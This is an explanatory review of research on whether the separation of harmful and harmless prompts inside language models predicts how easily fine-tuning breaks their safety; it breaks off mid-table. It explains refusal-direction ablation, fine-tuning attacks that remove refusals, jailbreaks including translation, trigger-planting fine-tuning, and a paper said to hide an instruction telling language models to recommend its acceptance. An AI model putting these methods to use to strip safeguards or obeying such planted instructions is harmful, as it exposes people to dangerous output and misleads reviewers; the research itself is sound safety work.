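# Does the internal separation of harmful and harmless requests predict how easily fine-tuning breaks a language model's safety?

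## How separation, the refusal direction and fragility are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To build an assistant, developers first train the network on a huge body of text, which produces the pretrained model. This model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Safety training then teaches it to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, which produces the aligned model. Companies and hobbyists often train the aligned model further on their own data to suit it to a task such as customer service or medical coding. This step, called fine-tuning, can weaken or remove the refusals, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

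In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a model's susceptibility to such losses of safety alignment fragility. In the case of fine-tuning, an aligned model is more fragile the less further training it takes to make it comply with harmful requests. We can test this directly by fine-tuning the model and counting how many harmful requests it then answers, but that takes time and covers only the fine-tuning data that someone thought to try. A measurement on the aligned model before any fine-tuning would be more convenient.

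The way a model represents prompts internally may predict how easily fine-tuning breaks its safety. Harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different patterns of numbers inside an aligned model, and refusal depends largely on a few features of those patterns. Researchers disagree about whether a very clear difference indicates that safety is more or less fragile. Nearly all the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters.

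### Layers, activations and token positions

A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers often a few thousand long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 42 in Google's Gemma-2-9B). Each layer uses the current token and the ones before it to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) write the activation for prompt $x$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ as $h_\ell^{(i)}(x)$.

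A 20-token prompt gives 640 activations in a 32-layer model, so every study has to choose which ones to measure. A common choice is those at the last token, since by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Chat models wrap the user's words in a template that adds marker tokens after the request, so "last token" can mean the end of the request or the end of the template. The difference can matter. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate one for refusal at a token after it.

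### The refusal direction

Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation for each prompt at the same layer and position. Each set has a mean. Subtracting one mean from the other gives the difference-in-means vector:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_\ell(x)$$

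Dividing $r_\ell$ by its own length gives a vector of length one, $\hat r$, the refusal direction. Ablation removes this direction from the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

The dot product $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction $\hat r$. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to $\hat r$ unchanged. In two dimensions, with $\hat r = (1, 0)$, ablation turns the activation $(4, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$.

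Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they computed candidate directions at different layers and token positions and selected one that controlled refusal well. Erasing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it to the activations made them refuse harmless ones.

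Only the change in behaviour under the interventions links the direction to refusal. The difference in means alone is weak evidence, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in vocabulary and topic, and $r_\ell$ includes any such differences too.

Later work has mostly supported the finding. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ablated the difference-in-means direction in four models, and harmful compliance rose sharply in all of them. Li and colleagues studied steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to push a model towards a trait such as openness or sycophancy. They compared each vector's angle to the refusal direction with its effect on safety under a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. In five of six models, the more closely a vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it cut harmful compliance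 (correlations between −0.92 and −0.95). The sixth and smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no clear relationship.

The method does not always work well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025), which argues that whole cones of directions can control refusal, found that only one combination of layer and token in Qwen 2.5 7B passed the 2024 selection rules. The method fails on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that ablating the direction taken at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of that model's refusals into coherent compliance. Ablating a direction averaged over the written reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

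A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of underspecified requests. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. It seems safest to treat the refusal direction as the single direction that most effectively controls refusal at a chosen place in the model, without assuming that it is the whole mechanism.

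### Measures of separation

Separation means how distinctly harmful and harmless prompts differ in activation space, and papers put a number on it in several ways.

The most direct way to measure separation is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$, with learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The probe labels a prompt harmful if its score exceeds a threshold. This threshold defines a flat boundary in activation space. The probe's accuracy is the share of prompts that fall on the correct side, so it depends on where the boundary lies.

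AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that dependence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Medical statisticians use the same quantity to compare diagnostic tests, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that it does not depend on an operating point. This is usually an advantage, but it can be a serious drawback for predicting refusals, as the worked example below shows.

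Cohen's d expresses the gap between two group means in units of their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar X_1 - \bar X_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two groups and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their sizes. To compute d for activations, researchers first project each activation onto one direction, which gives a single number per prompt. Cohen classed a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary. In practice d rarely falls outside the range from -3 to 3, according to *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for psychological data.

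Language models often reach that range. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, Lee and colleagues measured d between 2.71 and 3.23 on prompts they had not used to fit the direction, and linear probes classified 90% to 96% of prompts correctly. The value of d depends heavily on which token is measured. In five models with chat formatting, the peak d was between 2.78 and 7.35 at the final token and never above 0.26 at the first. Values of d from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the prompts, layer, token and direction all match.

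The Fisher ratio also compares the distance between groups with the spread within them. Along a single direction, its standard form is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, the squared gap between the means divided by the sum of the variances. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in the full activation space, dividing the distance between the two group means by the average distance of an activation from its own group's mean, without squaring either distance.

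The silhouette score measures how much closer each activation is to its own group than to the other group. For one activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to members of the other group. Its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the overall score is the mean over all activations. The score runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for groups that overlap heavily. In spaces with many dimensions, distances tend to become similar, which keeps the score low even when a classifier separates the groups well.

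In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, for example, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) classified toxic and non-toxic online comments from the final-token embeddings of two Qwen models. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, yet the silhouette scores were only 0.245 for the pretrained model and 0.198 for the instruction-tuned one, with Fisher ratios of 4.23 and 3.12. They attribute the instruction-tuned model's lower scores to alignment, but the models also differ in size (0.6 against 4 billion parameters), so the comparison cannot separate the effects of alignment and size.

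### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Suppose the scores of harmful prompts along some direction are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmless prompts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then d is 3, about the value measured in real models. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best threshold is halfway between the means, at 1.5, and correctly classifies Φ(1.5), or 93%, of each group.

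If fine-tuning then lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts centre on 0 and harmless ones on −3. The gap is still 3, the spread is still 1, and any harmful prompt that outscored a harmless one still does. But if the threshold stays at 1.5, only 7% of harmful prompts now score above it, because it is 1.5 standard deviations above their new mean. Almost all harmless prompts still score below it, so with equal groups the accuracy is about 53%, the average of 7% and 100%.

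| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 3 | 3 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fisher ratio (standard form) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Silhouette score | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy at a new best threshold | 93% | 93% |
| Accuracy at the old threshold | 93% | 53% |

If refusal depended on a fixed threshold on this score, the fine-tuned model would answer 93% of harmful prompts, even though every standard measure of separation would be unchanged. Whether real refusals work this way has to be tested, but *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found something similar in fine-tuned Llama models, where a probe trained before the attack kept an AUROC of at least 0.89 even as its threshold shifted.

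Other kinds of change do destroy the ranking. Sahoo and colleagues trained a classifier, froze it, and then disturbed the embeddings artificially. With random noise at 2.8% of the embedding's length, AUROC fell to 0.50. Such noise moves each prompt's embedding in a different direction, which scrambles their order. They report the same collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding, which is odd because a shared shift should leave a linear classifier's ranking almost unchanged. None of these disturbances came from fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about what fine-tuning does to a model's activations.

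### Fragility and the first evidence for it

The basic behavioural measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers, which some papers call the attack success rate. Li and colleagues also report a false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. To measure fragility, researchers either fine-tune a model with a fixed recipe and compare its harmful-compliance rate before and after, or add training examples until the model stops refusing harmful prompts.

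Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the early experiments that made the problem well known. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's public interface, GPT-3.5 Turbo. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and they calculated the share of answers that received a 5.

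Fine-tuning for five passes over 10 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for under $0.20, and Llama's from 0.3% to 50.0%. Ordinary data also weakened the safeguards, though less. A single pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, another general-purpose instruction set, did somewhat less damage to both models. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

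Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Their experiments did not distinguish between the two. They also found that some data is hard to classify as benign or harmful. Ten hand-written examples contained no harmful content but taught the model to adopt the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and fine-tuning on them raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

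Fine-tuning on harmless data can also break the safety of newer models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. At 200 examples, six of the models complied with all 50 harmful test prompts, while Gemma-2-9B averaged 68% compliance over repeated runs.

This looks far worse than the 16.1% for Llama-2 in 2023, but the two studies measured fragility differently, so the figures don't show that models have become more fragile. Qi and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights with the officially recommended settings and counted only answers with the top harmfulness grade. Lee and colleagues trained adapters on small subsets and combined a rule-based text match with an automated safety classifier. A fair comparison between models has to use the same fine-tuning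 setup and the same scoring method.

### A safety margin or a single point of failure

Two opposite hypotheses connect separation with fragility.

According to the safety-margin hypothesis, clear separation protects a model because fine-tuning has to move the activations further before the model confuses harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful mean in the worked example is 6 instead of 3, and the threshold is halfway at 3, the same downward shift of 3 leaves half of the harmful prompts above the threshold instead of 7%. Tan and colleagues lean towards this view and conjecture that fine-tuned models become unsafe because their activations lose separability. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, similarly treats low separation as a direct cause of failed defences. If the hypothesis is right, models with greater separation before fine-tuning should comply with harmful requests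 less often after it.

The single-point-of-failure hypothesis predicts the reverse when the separation lies along only a few directions. A model that relies on one direction to refuse can stop refusing after a single change. Coalson and Hong call such a mechanism fail-open, because a partial failure leads to compliance. All six jailbreak methods they examined weakened the activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. They propose training models to refuse through several independent directions, so that the others still work if one is lost.

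*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests where the concentration comes from. In a small OLMo model, training updates from refusals that open with the same few words pushed activations in much the same direction, which made the resulting behaviour easier to ablate. Lee and colleagues turned a related concern into a numerical forecast, the Geometric Fragility Score.

The two hypotheses don't always conflict, because the distance between a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests is a different quantity from the number of directions that carry refusal. If a model has a wide gap spread over many directions, both hypotheses predict that its safety will withstand fine-tuning well. They disagree about models with a wide gap that depends on only a few directions, which is roughly what the 2024 ablation results suggest many chat models are like.

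Both sides' arguments also have gaps. Tan and colleagues observed that separation falls during fine-tuning, but this does not establish that a model with more separation initially will hold out longer. The case for a single point of failure relies heavily on ablation and jailbreaks, which leave the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning can change any of the weights it trains. If fine-tuning mainly shifts scores past a fixed threshold, separation could stay intact while refusal disappears, and the amount of separation would matter only relative to the size of the shift. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring several aligned models, then fine-tuning them all with the same recipe. Preferably, the models would differ in little besides their separation.

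## Clear separation read as a sign of safety

The safety-margin hypothesis draws support from research on how safety training separates harmful from harmless requests. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found that the two kinds of request form distinct clusters in safety-trained models, and that more effective training moves the clusters further apart. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, used this separation to score how well aligned a model is. Both papers mostly examine a model's current behavior, including under jailbreaks, rather than how well its refusals survive later fine-tuning.

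### How safety training creates the clusters

Jain and colleagues built an artificial language to control exactly what counted as unsafe. They based it on the observation that many requests combine an operation with something to apply it to, and that neither is unsafe alone. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. In the artificial language, a grammar generates 15 to 25 symbols, and two operator tokens specify how the model should replace each symbol with another. For symbols from one part of the grammar, eight of the ten operators used in safety training are safe and two are unsafe. For the other part, it is the reverse.

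They first trained a model with about 3 million parameters and six layers to carry out any operation, which makes it the equivalent of an instruction-tuned model with no safety training. They then taught it to output a "null" token, its version of a refusal, for unsafe inputs. They compared three training methods:

- Supervised safety fine-tuning trains only on the preferred output.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses a rejected output, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to it.
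- Unlearning trains towards the preferred output and directly away from the rejected one.

They ran each method at two learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

To measure clustering, they computed the mean activation for safe inputs, $\mu_S$, and for unsafe inputs, $\mu_U$. They then compared each input's distance to the two means:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x)-\mu_U\rVert - \lVert a(x)-\mu_S\rVert$$

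An activation 5 units from the unsafe mean and 2 from the safe mean has a τ of 3. Separation is the average τ of safe inputs minus the average τ of unsafe ones. The activations here come from inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token on its own, not from the residual stream.

The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did, and DPO separated them more at the higher learning rate. The Fisher ratio also rose with safety training, so the gap between the clusters grew relative to the spread within them.

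DPO also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. Afterwards, a single direction accounted for over 62% of that cluster's spread (measured by the singular values of the covariance matrix), compared with 12% for the safe cluster. The training therefore produced both a wide gap between the clusters, which is protective under the safety-margin hypothesis, and a concentration in one direction, which looks more like a single point of failure. Some concentration is unsurprising in this task because every unsafe input has the same correct output.

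The weights show how the clusters form. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that safety training makes to the first weight matrix of an MLP. Its effect on an incoming activation $a$ is a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each term measures how far $a$ extends along an input direction $v_i$ and adds a proportional amount of an output direction $u_i$. Unsafe inputs extended well along the most important $v_i$ and safe inputs barely did, so safety training moved the unsafe inputs and left the safe ones roughly where they were. The unsafe inputs moved somewhere new because the $u_i$ lay largely outside the space of outputs that the old weights could produce.

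The result about $u_i$ is less striking than it sounds, because even a random direction would lie mostly outside the space of the matrix's outputs. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the 768 dimensions. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is better evidence, because a much smaller part of the weight changes from that training lay outside that space.

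Jain and colleagues also tested the weight change directly by scaling it from zero to 1.5 times its original size and adding it to the instruction-tuned model. Separation and the Fisher ratio rose steadily with the size of the change. For supervised fine-tuning, scaling the change beyond its original size made the model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss of performance on safe inputs. Resistance did not improve in this way for DPO or unlearning, so extra separation did not reliably make the model safer, even in this small model.

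The results on real models are broadly similar but harder to interpret. The team compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, largely written by GPT-4. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models but not in pretrained Llama-2. However, Sahoo and colleagues' classifiers could separate toxic from non-toxic comments in a pretrained Qwen model. The chat models had gone through both instruction training and safety training, and Meta had not released the version of Llama-2 between the two, so the comparison can't show which one created the clusters.

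The small models provide the most direct evidence on prediction. In the safety-trained ones, a greater distance between the mean activations of safe and attacked inputs correlated with safer behaviour. The instruction-tuned model showed no correlation. It had never learned to refuse, so a difference between the two kinds of input could not trigger a refusal. Separation can indicate safety only if the model uses it to decide what to refuse.

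### Jailbreaks, learning rate and later fine-tuning

All six safety-trained models output the null token on at least 99.6% of ordinary unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues then tried three jailbreaks. The first paired a safe operator with an unsafe one, and the second mixed symbols from the safe and unsafe parts of the grammar. The third used an operator that did the same thing as a familiar one but was missing from the safety training. This imitates translating a harmful request into another language. Translation worked on Llama-2 70B chat when they asked it in Kannada how to design a bomb. The table gives the success rate of each attack.

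| Training method | Learning rate | Mixed operators | Mixed symbols | Unfamiliar operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Supervised | 10⁻⁴ | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | 10⁻⁵ | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

The models with clearer clusters did much better against mixed operators, the weakest attack. Their advantage nearly disappeared against the two stronger attacks. Under DPO and unlearning, the higher learning rate made the model slightly more vulnerable to those two attacks, despite the clearer clusters.

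Jailbreaks succeeded because their activations resembled those of safe inputs. These activations extended only slightly along the $v_i$, so the safety update had little effect on them. The stronger the attack, the closer its cluster lay to the safe one. Separation also shrank as the researchers added more optimised vectors to the input, from one up to ten. A wide gap between ordinary safe and unsafe prompts is therefore weak evidence of safety against prompts designed to fall on the safe side.

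Jain and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the safety-trained models further, so they did not test whether the safety training would last. Their closest experiment added different amounts of the weight change from safety training. Read in reverse, its results show the clusters moving closer together as the safety training is gradually removed. But this exactly reverses the original weight change, and later fine-tuning may change the weights differently. The experiment also does not show whether a model with a wider gap between clusters would take longer to break.

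### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah and colleagues argue that a model's answers are an unreliable guide to its alignment because they vary with prompt wording and random sampling. Their Alignment Quality Index (AQI) instead scores the separation between the model's activations on safe and unsafe text. They propose it for detecting jailbreak risk and as an early warning during fine-tuning, where they say a fall of more than 10–20% tends to come before any visible loss of refusals. AQI is therefore mainly useful for monitoring a model as it changes, rather than for forecasting from the aligned model alone.

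The index combines two standard measures of clustering. Take $n$ activations, of which $n_S$ are safe and $n_U$ unsafe. Let $D$ be the distance between the two group means, and let $W$ now stand for the sum of squared distances from each activation to its own group's mean. The Xie–Beni index (XBI) is low when the groups are compact and far apart, and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) is high:

$$\text{XBI} = \frac{W}{nD^2}, \qquad \text{CHI} = (n-2)\,\frac{n_S n_U}{n}\cdot\frac{D^2}{W}$$

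$$\text{AQI} = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{\text{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{CHI}$$

The weight λ is 0.5 by default. Borah and colleagues combine the measures because they regard XBI as sensitive to local compactness and CHI to global separation. With two labelled groups, however, both depend on the same ratio, $D^2/W$. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$\text{CHI} = \frac{(n-2)\,n_S n_U}{n^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\text{XBI}}$$

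For a fixed set of prompts, CHI is a constant times 1/XBI, so combining them adds no information. In the earlier worked example, where the means are three standard deviations apart, 1/XBI is 9. With 500 prompts of each kind, CHI is about 2,250 and makes up almost the whole index. The researchers normalise the published scores to run from 0 to 1. Like the other separation measures, AQI would miss the uniform shift in the worked example.

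Before computing the index, Borah and colleagues pool the layers into one vector per text:

$$\tilde h = \sum_{l} \alpha_l h_l, \qquad \alpha_l \ge 0, \qquad \sum_l \alpha_l = 1$$

The language model stays fixed, and only the weights $\alpha_l$ are learned. Training penalises any safe and unsafe pair whose pooled vectors are closer than a chosen margin, which favours the layers that best separate safe from unsafe. An appendix describes a different method, which weights each layer by its similarity to a reference vector for safe text. With the learned weights, the index measures roughly the best separation available in the model, whether or not the model uses those layers when it refuses.

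The test set, LITMUS, contains 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. The safe ones come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the unsafe ones come from three collections of harmful or hateful text. This contrast is weak because a question like "Which planet is known as the 'Red Planet'?" differs from a request for a phishing script in topic and style as well as harmfulness. A model could therefore separate the two without any safety training.

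The main experiment compared three versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B. The version trained with DPO had an AQI of 0.85, the one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback 0.78, and the one fine-tuned on general conversations with no safety signal 0.65. GPT-4's ratings of their answers followed the same order, at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.60. On adversarial prompts, the DPO model's AQI fell to 0.40 and its rating to 0.42. AQI therefore tracked current behaviour in this experiment, though three models is a very small sample.

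They also present the index's stability as an advantage. When they raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes a model's word choices more random, the GPT-4 rating fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. But the model was giving worse answers at the higher temperature, and AQI barely reflected the decline.

### The index before and after fine-tuning

Unlike the 2024 study, *Beyond Refusals* includes later fine-tuning. In one test, Borah and colleagues trained the DPO model further on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while the GPT-4 rating fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. They interpret this as damage that had not yet appeared in the outputs.

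That may be right, but they did not continue training to see whether the model's behaviour then got worse, so the drop could equally be a false alarm. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found nearly the opposite, with separation still high after an attack on the model's safety. Either separation or behaviour can evidently change without the other.

An appendix reports a larger test, in which eight models went through "noisy" fine-tuning that also planted triggers for unsafe behaviour. It gives each model's final AQI and the percentage by which the score fell, so we can calculate the starting score.

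| Model | Starting AQI (calculated) | AQI after fine-tuning | Loss | Trigger attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA | 0.91 | 0.25 | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA-1.3B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-1.3B | 0.94 | 0.34 | 63.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.91 | 0.36 | 60.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 47.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.91 | 0.55 | 39.6% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.93 | 0.66 | 29.0% | 56.3% |
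| LLaMA-65B | 0.94 | 0.75 | 20.2% | 42.5% |

All eight models started with an AQI between about 0.91 and 0.94 but lost 20% to 72% of it, so the starting AQI would have been almost useless for predicting which models were fragile. Model size was a far better guide, with larger models generally losing less. Because the starting scores hardly varied, the test can't rule out that a much lower score would have indicated a more fragile model, but it does suggest that a high score doesn't guarantee durability. The AQI after fine-tuning closely tracked the attack success rate, but by then anyone could measure the behaviour directly.

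I would put limited weight on any of these numbers.

The protocol for the eight-model test describes the scoring method but not the training data. TinyLLaMA's score before any attack is 0.91 in one table and 0.58 in another. For a batch of 128 texts, the paper reports an XBI of 0.097 and a CHI of 18.2, but under its main formulas that XBI would give a CHI above 300 if the groups were the same size. The published version also contains leftover chatbot markup and an instruction for language models to recommend accepting the paper.

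Even with cleaner data, the index would be hard to use for forecasting. Borah and colleagues warn that raw scores are not comparable between model families, because depth, activation size and tokenisation affect them. Predicting which of several models will lose its safety first requires that comparison. Lee and colleagues tried to make this comparison with the Geometric Fragility Score, in which clear separation counts as a risk.

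## The Geometric Fragility Score and its test on seven models

In June 2026 Lee and colleagues proposed the Geometric Fragility Score (GFS), a number computed from an aligned model before fine-tuning. A higher score should mean that the model will lose its refusals more easily. They then fine-tuned seven models, the most direct test so far of whether separation predicts fragility. The detailed results give little support for using the score as a forecast, although the model with the lowest score did refuse the most at the end of the test.

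### How the score works

The calculation needs an aligned model, the pretrained model behind it, and matched sets of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Lee and colleagues run both models on all the prompts and record the activations at the last token in every layer. For each layer $\ell$ they then do three things:

1. They look for the direction $v_\ell$ that stands out most after alignment. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Contrastive PCA looks for one along which the aligned model's activations vary a lot and the pretrained model's vary little. In its standard form, it picks the vector of length one that maximises $v^\top (C_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{pretrained}})\,v$. Each $C$ is a covariance matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for variation that the pretrained model already had.
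2. They project the aligned model's activations onto $v_\ell$ and compute Cohen's d between the harmful and harmless prompts, $d_\ell$.
3. They compute $c_\ell$, the absolute cosine between $v_\ell$ and the refusal direction at that layer. It is 1 if the two lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.

The score adds up the results over all $L$ layers, with more weight on later ones:

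$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,(1-c_\ell)$$

For example, layer 24 of 32 contributes 0.75 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.8 if its d is 3 and its cosine is 0.2. If the cosine is 0.8 instead, the layer contributes 0.45.

Separation raises the score, and overlap with the refusal direction lowers it, because a model can represent harmful and harmless prompts very differently along directions that have little to do with refusing. Lee and colleagues suggest that refusal close to the usual refusal direction may be harder for a small update to erase completely, though they call this an interpretation, not a proof. The score fits neither the safety-margin hypothesis, because it treats separation as a risk, nor the single-point-of-failure hypothesis, because it treats concentration along the refusal direction as protection.

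There is also a problem with treating separation and overlap as two independent terms. Because the refusal direction joins the two group means, which are a distance $D_\ell$ apart, the gap between them along $v_\ell$ is $D_\ell c_\ell$. Let $s_\ell$ be the pooled standard deviation along $v_\ell$. Then, if both measurements use the same prompts,

$$|d_\ell|\,(1-c_\ell) = \frac{D_\ell}{s_\ell}\,c_\ell\,(1-c_\ell)$$

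The product $c(1-c)$ is largest at a cosine of 0.5 and falls to zero at cosines of 0 and 1. A low score can therefore come from almost no overlap with the refusal direction or from near-total overlap. In the four models that Lee and colleagues studied most closely, the cosine averaged between 0.10 and 0.33 across layers, so more overlap would raise the score, other things being equal.

Starling-LM-7B-alpha, one of the paper's outliers, fits this pattern. Its refusal direction lies 76.7° away from the space spanned by the top five contrastive directions, the widest angle among eight models, yet it had the lowest score in that group. This suggests that overlap is not the only thing that lowers the score.

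### The scores of sixteen models

Comparing all the layers and choosing the one with the greatest separation could inflate d. Lee and colleagues checked this by fitting the direction on half the prompts and measuring d on the other half. The separation is clearly real, since d fell by only 0.07 on average over 14 models and the lowest held-out value was 1.69, for Qwen-2.5-3B.

They ranked sixteen models by GFS, using prompts without chat formatting. In the table, RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback and SFT for supervised fine-tuning. ORPO is a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

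| Model | Alignment method | Peak d | GFS | Fine-tuned in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | DPO | 3.65 | 2.333 | No |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 3.93 | 2.285 | Yes |
| Zephyr-7B-β | DPO | 4.51 | 2.185 | No |
| Notus-7B-v1 | DPO | 4.18 | 2.126 | No |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | RLHF + SFT | 3.28 | 1.899 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RLHF + SFT | 3.43 | 1.868 | No |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RLHF + SFT | 3.01 | 1.670 | Yes |
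| Llama-3.1-8B | RLHF + SFT | 2.44 | 1.597 | Yes |
| Orpo-Llama-3-8B | ORPO | 2.93 | 1.557 | No |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | RLHF + SFT | 3.27 | 1.484 | No |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | RLHF + SFT | 2.72 | 1.469 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | RLHF + SFT | 2.46 | 1.468 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | RLHF + SFT | 3.38 | 1.315 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | SFT | 3.53 | 1.279 | No |
| Yi-1.5-9B | RLHF + SFT | 3.08 | 0.962 | No |
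| Mistral-Nemo-12B | RLHF + SFT | 3.00 | 0.160 | No |

GFS ranks the four models trained only with DPO as the most fragile. They also have the four highest peak values of d, consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that DPO produces clearer clusters than supervised training. The Alignment Quality Index is based on much the same observation but treats clear separation as a sign of good alignment, and it ranked a DPO model as the best aligned of three versions of Llama-2.

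A random ranking would put four particular models in the top four places about once in 1,820 tries. This figure overstates the evidence because three of the four derive from the same Mistral model. Lee and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis about alignment methods.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

The fine-tuning test covered the four main models (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and three others that rarely complied with harmful requests before fine-tuning. The table lists the models in order of GFS and shows how often each complied with harmful requests before and after LoRA training on 5 to 200 harmless examples.

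| Model | GFS | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
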